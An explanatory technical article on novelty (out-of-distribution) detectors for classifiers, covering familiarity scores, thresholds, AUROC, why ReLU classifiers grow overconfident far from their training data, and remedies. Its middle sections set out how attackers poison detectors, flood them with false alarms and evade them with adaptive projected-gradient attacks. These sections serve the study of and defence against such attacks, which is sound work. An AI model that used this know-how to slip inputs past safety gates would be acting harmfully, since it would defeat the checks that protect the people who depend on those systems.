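# Overconfidence far from training data and adversarial attacks on novelty detectors

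## How a novelty detector works and where it can be attacked

A novelty detector flags inputs unlike a machine-learning system's training data. Engineers pair one with a classifier because an ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs. Given an image of an aeroplane, the network will still label it cat or dog, and may do so with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish the two animals.

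The literature also uses the names out-of-distribution detector and anomaly detector. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the probability distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace several research fields that grew up separately around this one problem and whose names people now use more or less interchangeably. Practitioners meet it often. When Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 of them for their five main troubles with models in production, 17 named out-of-distribution data and 9 named adversarial attacks. (The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts.)

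### From logits to a familiarity score

For each class it knows, a classifier computes a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox gives one photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 58.32, gives the class probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, 0.936 for cat.

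Only the differences between logits matter: 0, −3 and −4 give exactly the same three probabilities. The size of those differences matters a great deal, though. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 lifts the confidence to 0.997, and nothing in the formula asks whether the logits grew because the photograph shows an excellent cat or because it lies far from anything in the training set. (For networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, a theorem shows that confidence climbs towards certainty along almost every line leading away from the data.)

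High confidence alone is poor evidence that an input resembles the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually got more than that. When a random digit was compared with a random noise image, the classifier was more confident about the digit about nine times in ten, which is enough to build a detector on.

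The detector computes a familiarity score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $t$. If $s(x) \geq t$ it accepts the input; otherwise it raises an alarm. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) still describes this as the dominant design. What varies is the score:

- Softmax confidence is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, and it remains competitive.
- The energy score is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which keeps the overall size of the logits that softmax throws away: it is 4.07 for the logits 4, 1, 0 and only 0.07 for 0, −3, −4. (By convention "energy" is this number with a minus sign, so familiar inputs have low energy.)
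- Distance scores measure how far an input's features, usually the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, lie from the features of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, measures to the nearest class average and allows for how widely the data spread in each direction.
- Density scores come from a model of how probable each possible input is, and treat improbable ones as novel.
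- Reconstruction scores come from a network that learned to compress and rebuild the training data; a large error in rebuilding an input counts as a sign of novelty.

Each of these measures novelty only indirectly. A classifier can have low confidence on a familiar photograph because it is unsure which of two familiar classes fits, and its training doesn't require it to learn features that its task doesn't need. Salehi and colleagues report that some density models assign higher probability to abnormal inputs than to normal ones, and that shifting a normal image by a single pixel can produce a large reconstruction error.

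### The threshold and its two errors

The two errors a detector can make are false acceptances, where it lets through a novel or harmful input, and false alarms, where it flags a familiar, harmless one. The table shows the results for ten invented inputs to the cat, dog and fox classifier at three thresholds, with softmax confidence as the score.

| Input | Kind | Score | t = 0.50 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.96 |
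|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in daylight | familiar | 0.99 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Dog in daylight | familiar | 0.97 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Wolf | novel | 0.95 | false acceptance | false acceptance | alarm |
| Fox in snow | familiar | 0.93 | accepted | accepted | false alarm |
| Cat behind glass | familiar | 0.86 | accepted | accepted | false alarm |
| Hyena | novel | 0.81 | false acceptance | false acceptance | alarm |
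| Teddy bear | novel | 0.70 | false acceptance | alarm | alarm |
| Blurred dog | familiar | 0.62 | accepted | false alarm | false alarm |
| Aeroplane | novel | 0.55 | false acceptance | alarm | alarm |
| Random noise | novel | 0.40 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Errors | | | 4 false acceptances, 0 false alarms | 2 false acceptances, 1 false alarm | 0 false acceptances, 3 false alarms |

No threshold removes both errors, because the wolf scores higher than three familiar animals. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. Here the familiar input scores higher in 20 of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

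A detector's AUROC depends on which novel inputs it is tested on. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), the AUROC of one detector on one image classifier ranged from about 0.73 to 0.96 across different sets of novel images. Li and colleagues found a much lower score when they trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

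A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still perform badly at the chosen threshold. Li and colleagues tested detectors that compute their scores from the logits of 14 large image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the novel images, even without an attack.

### What happens after an alarm

A novelty detector is a safety gate when its alarm can stop an action, make the system withhold an answer, or call a human. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the standard cases: a driving system should hand control to a person when it encounters an unfamiliar scene, and a diagnostic system without a detector may mistake a disease absent from its training data for one it was trained on.

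All of these responses have drawbacks. A car that brakes for every odd shadow endangers the traffic behind it. A diagnostic system that abstains gives the doctor no help with that case, and a person who must review every alarm has limited time. Sometimes an alarm is the wrong response even to real novelty. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital may well want its model to cope with images from another hospital's scanner rather than refuse them. These drawbacks also give an attacker a second target. Kloft and Laskov (2010) observe in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that someone can defeat a detector by sending so much nonsense that its operator switches it off.

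### Four places to attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a classification of attacks on learning systems that the field still uses, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, worked it out with examples from spam filtering. One division concerns timing. A "causative" attack changes what the system learns, while an "exploratory" attack leaves training alone and exploits the errors of the finished system. The other concerns the error that the attacker wants. "Integrity" attacks aim at false acceptances and "availability" attacks mostly at false alarms. (The 2006 definition of availability was broader and covered any flood of errors, of either kind, that makes the system unusable.)

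| | Aiming at false acceptances | Aiming at false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At training time | Poisoning: crafted messages teach a spam filter to pass a coming campaign | Poisoning: spam padded with everyday words teaches the filter to block ordinary mail |
| At the time of use | Evasion, including mimicry: a spammer swaps telltale words for synonyms | Evasion that makes a familiar input look novel; flooding with junk that sets off alarms |

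A poisoning attack feeds the detector crafted training data so that it later misjudges inputs. Barreno and colleagues give an example for a filter based only on single words. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?". Both messages use the same words, so a filter that learns to pass the harmless one will also pass the spam.

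An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a fixed detector misjudges it. In mimicry, a type of evasion, the attacker reaches a harmful goal using only behaviour that the detector has learned as normal. In a flooding attack, the attacker sets off alarms on purpose, so the inputs need no disguise.

Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks in the lower right cell. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training usually has easier methods. In their hypothetical example, a network defence blocks any machine that seems to send intrusions. An attacker can forge intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine, and the defence will block that machine. They also added a third axis, which runs from attacks on one chosen input to attacks on any input that will do. This affects difficulty, because getting one particular message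 past a filter is harder than getting some message past it.

### Chance, optimisers and opponents

Unusual inputs reach a detector from three kinds of source. Some arise by chance, because of fog, a new camera, or a disease that was missing from the training set. Others come from an optimiser, a process that searches many candidates for one that does well on some objective. For example, a program may propose molecules and keep those that a learned model rates highest. An optimiser has no hostile purpose, but the inputs it produces are selected rather than accidental. The third source is an opponent, who selects inputs to make the detector fail.

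Published detection rates are nearly always measured on novel inputs drawn by chance, not chosen by an attacker. A rate of 99.9% means that, on average over the test collection, one novel input in a thousand gets through. Suppose an attacker needs only one success and submits a thousand different novel inputs from that collection. If the detector's errors on them are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. This attack takes no skill, and an attacker who can work out where the detector errs needs to submit only one input.

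Much the same problem arises with the optimiser. If it ranks a million candidates and delivers the best, the detector's average accuracy over the million is a poor guide to its accuracy on that one, because the features that made the candidate stand out may also mislead the detector. Detection rates rest on the assumption that test data and later data share a distribution, and Barreno and colleagues identify violations of this assumption as the central problem of secure learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that predict and act in the physical world, where evidence that a system resists random corruption is not evidence that it resists an adversary who adapts.

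If a strong attacker searches hard for a fault and finds none, that is good evidence that random trials won't trigger one either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, whereas a deliberate search might find the fault.

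### How an opponent searches

Any claim about attacks needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that attack success rates are meaningless without one, and that rates measured under different threat models cannot be compared.

For images, researchers usually describe what the attacker can do with a perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to an input. The budget is commonly a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets every value move up or down by four steps, which is hard to see. This limit is a convenience, and Carlini and colleagues note that for malware the size of the change hardly matters as long as the altered program still does its harm.

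The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used against classifiers. They climbed the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. Against a detector, the attacker can climb the familiarity score instead:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\left(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x s(x_i)\right)$$

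The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient $\nabla_x s$, which gives how fast the score rises as each pixel brightens. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the score. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has gone over the limit. The attacker repeats these steps, often tens of times and from several starting points. Subtracting the step instead of adding it lowers the score, which makes the detector flag a familiar image as novel.

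A simplified case shows why such small changes can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. A budget of 3/255 allows each number to change by about 0.012. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.012 × 0.001, or about 1.8. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.005, almost 400 times less. So a detector can withstand random noise but fail against an attacker who searches for the right changes within the same budget. Real detectors aren't linear, but budgets of this size are enough to defeat some of them. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), an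 attack reduced the AUROC of three detectors based on reconstruction error to 0.5 or less at budgets of 3/255 or 4/255. Below 0.5, a detector tends to rank fakes as more genuine than real images, and at 0 it would rank every fake above every real image.

PGD needs gradients, and therefore knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about how it works inside, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the verdicts. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge; NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Security researchers generally refuse to test a detector only against attackers without inside knowledge, because they follow Kerckhoffs' principle that a defence should not depend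 on keeping its design secret. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who can listen to the same network traffic as a detector can train a close copy of it, and Barreno and colleagues add that even a reply like "Request denied" lets an outsider map which inputs pass.

An attacker who knows about the detector can design the attack to evade it. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to take a harmful input for a harmless one. An attack on the classifier alone may well produce an image that the detector flags. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence it faces, searches for an image that the classifier takes for harmless and that also scores above $t$. Carlini and colleagues hold that tests against attacks that ignore the defence are of very limited use. They also caution that a failed PGD attack may only mean that the defence has made the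 gradients uninformative, in which case the dangerous inputs still exist and a different search may find them.

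## Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from their training data

A ReLU classifier assigns a confidence close to 1 to almost every input that is far enough from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their proof relies only on the structure of such networks, so the result holds regardless of the classification task or how well the network was trained. A detector that uses softmax confidence as its familiarity score will therefore accept some inputs that are extremely far from the training data.

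### Affine pieces

Each ReLU receives a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, and is on if the result is positive and off otherwise. Given one pattern of on and off, all that remains of the network is a chain of weighted sums and constants, and such a chain collapses into a single formula for the logits:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row per class, and $a$ holds one constant per class. Functions of this form are called affine.

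Inputs that share a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs form a region, and the network is affine on each region. Each region is defined by one linear inequality per ReLU, so it is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. All of this also holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

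A toy network with two inputs, $u$ and $v$, has a cat logit of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and a dog logit of $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. This divides the input plane into four regions, and both logits are linear within each.

| Region | Cat logit | Dog logit | Confidence far from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| u > 0, v > 0 | u | v/2 | tends to 1, except along the line v = 2u |
| u > 0, v ≤ 0 | u | 0 | tends to 1 for cat |
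| u ≤ 0, v > 0 | 0 | v/2 | tends to 1 for dog |
| u ≤ 0, v ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | stays at 0.5 |

### The theorem and its proof

Take an input $x$ and multiply all its numbers by a scale $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray from the origin. (Engineers usually rescale training data to small values, so a large $\alpha$ also means far from the data.)

The ray eventually enters a region and never leaves it. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it also contains everything between them. The ray therefore can't return to a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it can change regions only finitely many times.

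In that last region the logits follow one affine formula. Write $v_k$ for the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, and $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ for the sum of the products of its entries with those of $x$. The gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is then

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + (a_k - a_l)$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. If no other class ties with it, its lead over every rival grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the constants soon stop mattering. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_k}$ gives

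$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x))}}$$

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so $p_k$ tends to 1.

More exactly, suppose that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region. Then for almost every $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, some scale $\alpha > 0$ and class $k$ give $p_k(\alpha x) \geq 1 - \epsilon$, and $p_k(\alpha x)$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ tends to infinity.

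On the toy network's ray through $u = 1$, $v = 1$, the cat logit at scale $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ and the dog logit is $\alpha/2$, so the gap is $0.5\alpha$. Confidence in "cat" rises from 0.62 at scale 1 to 0.993 at scale 10 and 0.99995 at scale 20, even though scaling the input does not make it more like a cat.

"Almost every" allows for ties. On the ray through $u = 1$, $v = 2$, both logits equal $\alpha$, so confidence stays at 0.5 at any distance. Such directions have zero volume among all directions, and a slight turn away from one breaks the tie. On the ray through $u = 1$, $v = 2.1$, the gap is $0.05\alpha$, so the classifier predicts dog, but reaching the same confidence takes ten times the distance.

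The region where $u$ and $v$ are both negative shows why the condition on rows is needed. Both ReLUs are off there, so both rows of $V$ are zero and confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the network's output is constant anyway, and a violation would exempt only the inputs in that one region from the result. They also know of no way to enforce a violation during training as a remedy for overconfidence. The condition is slightly stronger than the proof needs, since the proof still works if the identical rows belong to classes that don't have the highest output.

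The theorem doesn't specify which class receives the high confidence or how large $\alpha$ must be. It also doesn't imply that confidence rises steadily as $\alpha$ grows, since the ray may first cross regions where confidence falls.

### Other scores from the same logits

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence on familiar data, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 10$, the toy network's confidence at scale 20 drops from 0.99995 to 0.73, but it is back at 0.99995 by scale 200. The temperature only multiplies the distance at which the network becomes certain, here by 10. With two classes, it doesn't change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so the detector's AUROC stays the same.

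A reject option, which makes the classifier abstain when confidence is below a threshold, does not solve the problem either. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy network abstains on this ray up to scale 4.4 and answers everywhere beyond it, when it should abstain on the more distant inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 moves the changeover to scale 18.4 but makes the network reject many more familiar inputs.

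The energy score can fail in the same way. When the winning logit grows, as it does here, the score grows too, and the input looks more and more familiar. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. That is right for confidence but seems too strong for the logits, because a rule that flagged unusually large logits as well as small ones could catch many of these inputs. Standard detectors don't do this because they use a one-sided threshold.

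Another idea is to train several networks and look for disagreement. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studied four measures of uncertainty for such ensembles and for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. The measures were confidence; the variance of the class probabilities across networks; the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads over the classes; and mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks from that entropy to isolate their disagreement. If one coordinate of the input grows while the others stay constant, all four measures approach fixed values, provided $V$ has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up for each network.

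These limiting values depend on how the networks extrapolate. Suppose five networks each become certain in the limit. If all five predict cat, the variance, entropy and mutual information all go to zero, and the input looks familiar. If four predict cat and one predicts dog, the average prediction is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog, and the mutual information settles at 0.50, which may well be high enough to flag the input as novel. The result is therefore weaker than the theorem about a single network's confidence. It rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but the limiting value could still be above the detection threshold.

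Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. A single network, a network with dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had unbounded regions of constant certainty away from the data. The effect was less apparent in an ensemble trained to make its members differ. The main exceptions lay along the boundaries between classes. In one of their plots, only about 6.3% of the points violated the condition on zero entries. Their argument doesn't cover discrete inputs, such as categories, because those cannot grow without limit.

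### How far is far enough

Hein and colleagues also measured how far they had to scale up images of uniform random noise, starting from a factor of 1, before a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. They ran 10,000 trials for each network and compared plain training with ACET, which trains the network to have low confidence on noise. They then clipped the rescaled noise to the valid image range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how often confidence exceeded 95%.

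| Training images | Median scale, plain | Median scale, ACET | Above 95% after clipping, plain | Above 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

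Inputs don't have to be very far from the training data for the plain networks to become certain. Multiplying noise by 1.5 was typically enough for the digit classifier. ACET moved the point of certainty outwards on three of the four datasets, and extremely far for MNIST, but it couldn't eliminate it on any of them because an ACET network is still a ReLU network.

The clipped images don't lie on the ray, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, but they are more worrying than the unclipped ones because they are valid inputs. At a scale of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, leaving a nearly white picture with scattered specks. The plain CIFAR-10 network was confident about almost all such pictures. On CIFAR-100, ACET left the median scale at 9.9 but cut the share of overconfident clipped images from 99.8% to zero, so a network can behave well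 on valid images and still be overconfident beyond them.

### Inputs with and without a ceiling

Certainty in the limit requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, and for images the theorem is mainly a warning about what the architecture does when nothing restrains it. Plenty of other inputs have no natural ceiling, such as a sum of money or the time since some event. (They are also the easiest to guard: a plain range check on the raw numbers, before they enter the network, catches any value far outside the training range.)

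Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, studied a case where the growing input is time. Their networks estimate how far a patient's disease has advanced from a brain scan and its date. Only the date grows, so they first extended the theorem to inputs of which only a part is scaled. The proof is short. The coordinates that stay constant add a constant to each sum in the first layer, and this acts as an extra bias. What is left is a smaller ReLU network whose inputs all grow, and the original theorem applies to it. (The rows of $V$ then have to differ in the columns that belong to the growing inputs.)

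They trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on some of the same study's participants many years later. For a ReLU network that used only the current scan and date, the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.10 within the training years to 0.52 for scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 for scans from 2023 to 2025. The test sets were small (92 and 11 observations), and the patients had also aged, so the date was not the only change. A simulation with ten levels of severity gives cleaner evidence. Accuracy fell from 78% inside the training window, which was a little over a year long, to 14% outside it. The calibration error outside the window was 0.64, which implies an average confidence of about 0.78. The networks became this overconfident within a few years of their training data, not only infinitely far from it.

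For ordinary kinds of novelty in images and text, however, the evidence suggests that networks become less confident far from their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. The more an evaluation set differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the best constant prediction a network could make without using its input. For a classifier, that prediction is the class frequencies of the training set, so with ten equally common classes confidence falls towards 0.1.

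They traced this to the size of the features. Later weight matrices mostly amplify the directions that training inputs occupy. The features of shifted inputs align less with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. This fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that classifiers are usually less confident on random noise than on real digits.

The two results are compatible. Rotating a digit changes the direction of the input and hardly affects its length, whereas the theorem covers inputs whose length increases while their direction stays fixed. Kang and colleagues describe a tendency with known exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose a different reconciliation in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that runaway extrapolation occurs only in networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation,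 and point out that a softmax output cannot diverge. That is true, but a bounded output can converge to either certainty or caution, so boundedness alone doesn't determine whether a classifier becomes overconfident.

### Smooth activations

Many current networks use GELU or SiLU in place of ReLU. These functions are curved, so the network has no affine regions and the proof above doesn't apply. Ulmer and Cinà left the case of GELU open. The conclusion still holds, but it requires a different argument.

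GELU outputs $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For negative $t$, where ReLU outputs 0, *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) bounds the size of GELU's output by $\phi(t)$, the height of the standard normal curve at $t$. For positive $t$, where ReLU outputs $t$, GELU falls short of $t$ by at most the same amount. GELU therefore differs from ReLU by at most $\phi(t)$, which is about 0.0000015 at $t = 5$ or $t = -5$.

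Along a ray $\alpha x$, each sum in the first layer has the form $\alpha s + b$. If the slope $s$ is not zero, the sum tends to plus or minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, and the difference between GELU and ReLU vanishes. If $s$ is zero, the sum is constant and so is the output. Either way, the output is a multiple of $\alpha$ plus a constant plus an error that vanishes. By the same reasoning, the next layer turns inputs of this form into outputs of this form, and so on up to the logits. The slopes of the logits are the logits that a ReLU network with the same weights, but no biases, would give for $x$. If one class has the largest slope, its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and its confidence tends to 1. The same argument applies to SiLU, which approaches ReLU in the same way. Since the class probabilities of each network converge, the ensemble measures do too.

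Measurements by Rocha and colleagues support this. They trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output grew almost linearly in both directions, with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. A single GELU flattens out on its negative side, but 34 of the units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some were active on each side. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 behaved like this. The other had only positive input weights and flattened out on the left. These networks estimate a number and don't classify, but the same kind of linear growth in a classifier's logits drives its softmax to certainty.

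Older activations such as tanh and the sigmoid level off on both sides. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that when such networks have a single input variable, their outputs approach constants exponentially fast as the input grows. Along a ray, a classifier's logits therefore approach constants too, and its confidence settles at some level below 1. That level may still be very high. With two classes, a final logit gap of 8 gives a confidence of 0.9997. The limits also needn't match the network's behaviour at the edge of the data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ over the same range, its output levelled off near 20 and 23, although the target at the edge was 9.

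### Networks that normalise before the last layer

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that, for confidence to reach 1 in the limit, the gap between the winning logit and every other logit must grow without bound. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any architecture that keeps the logits bounded. Layer normalisation does this by rescaling each input's features to a standard size. Batch normalisation doesn't, because it rescales by averages from the training data, so a distant input remains distant.

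This exempts most of today's best-known models. According to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, virtually all widely used language models normalise their features just before the last linear layer, which confines their logits to the surface of a fixed ellipse in many dimensions. (For text the question hardly arises, since tokens come from a finite vocabulary and nobody can multiply a sentence by ten. It matters for networks that take in sensor readings or other continuous quantities.)

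How tight is the bound? A common variant, RMSNorm, divides the $d$ features by their root mean square and multiplies each by a learned weight. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) derives that the result is never longer than $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest of those weights, $\gamma_{\max}$. If $w_k$ and $w_l$ are the last layer's weights for two classes with equal biases, it follows that

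$$|f_k - f_l| \leq \|w_k - w_l\| \, \gamma_{\max} \sqrt{d}$$

With invented but ordinary values of 4,096 features, a $\gamma_{\max}$ of 1, and weight vectors whose difference has length 0.5, the gap can be as large as 32. Even with 100,000 rival classes, the bound then allows a confidence of about $1 - 10^{-9}$. Normalisation therefore prevents confidence from reaching 1 in the limit, but it still allows all the overconfidence that matters in practice.

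Normalisation doesn't make confidence fall with distance. In a ReLU or GELU network with a single normalisation before its last layer, the features before normalisation are roughly $\alpha$ times a fixed vector far out along a ray, where $\alpha$ is the distance along the ray. The normalisation divides out $\alpha$, so the logits approach values that depend only on the ray's direction.

Trained models can still use the normalisation to lower their confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes "confidence neurons" in the GPT-2 language models. These neurons add a large vector to the features in a direction that has little effect on the last layer's output. The final normalisation then shrinks the rest of the features, which evens out the output probabilities without changing their order. In versions of the models without layer normalisation, these neurons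 had almost no effect. Longer features can therefore mean lower confidence, the reverse of what happens in a plain ReLU classifier, but only because the model learned this mechanism during training.

Normalisation earlier in the network can help too. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence to estimate a number. One layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network bounds the expected output for every possible input, while without any, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. They also trained ordinary networks to predict a property of protein structure, using proteins with a small surface area, and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance among the large proteins, against 31% for the network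 without it, although all did about equally well on small ones. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because Ziomek and colleagues also show that no single bound covers every setting of the weights that fits the training data equally well.

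## Models whose confidence falls with distance from the data

A detector needs confidence to fall towards chance ($1/K$ for $K$ classes) as inputs move away from the training data, so a ceiling just below 1 is not enough. Several constructions provably make confidence fall this way, or at least stop it from rising. They differ mainly in where they measure distance and what they assume about novel inputs.

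### Radial basis functions

An older kind of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network, behaves this way without modification. It stores the training inputs $x_l$ and computes each logit as a weighted sum of similarities to them:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The similarity is 1 at a training input and drops quickly with distance, at a rate that $\gamma$ controls. Far from all the training inputs, every logit is close to zero, so the softmax gives all classes nearly the same probability.

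Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{jl} - w_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes. No similarity exceeds $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ as soon as

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

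With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this distance is 2.64. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases it only to 3.40.

The weakness is that $r$ is a distance between raw inputs. This is a poor measure of similarity for images, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values. Hein and colleagues called finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem, and didn't propose going back to RBF networks.

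### Density models beside the classifier

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, kept the ReLU classifier and added two density models, $q_{\text{in}}$ for familiar data and $q_{\text{out}}$ for unfamiliar data. The final prediction mixes the classifier's probabilities $p_k$ with a uniform guess:

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)\, p_k(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)\, \frac{1}{K}}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

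Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally likely beforehand, as in the paper's experiments, and a classifier with ten classes is completely certain of its answer. The final confidence is 0.991 where the familiar density is 100 times the unfamiliar one, 0.55 where the two are equal, and 0.109 where the familiar density is a hundredth of the unfamiliar one. If the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density goes to zero with distance, the final confidence approaches 0.1, even if the classifier itself remains overconfident.

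Meinke and Hein ensured this by building both densities from Gaussians and making every Gaussian in $q_{\text{out}}$ wider than every Gaussian in $q_{\text{in}}$. Far enough out, a wider Gaussian always exceeds a narrower one. They derived an explicit distance beyond which no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$. More powerful density models exist, but there was no direct way to control their values far from the data.

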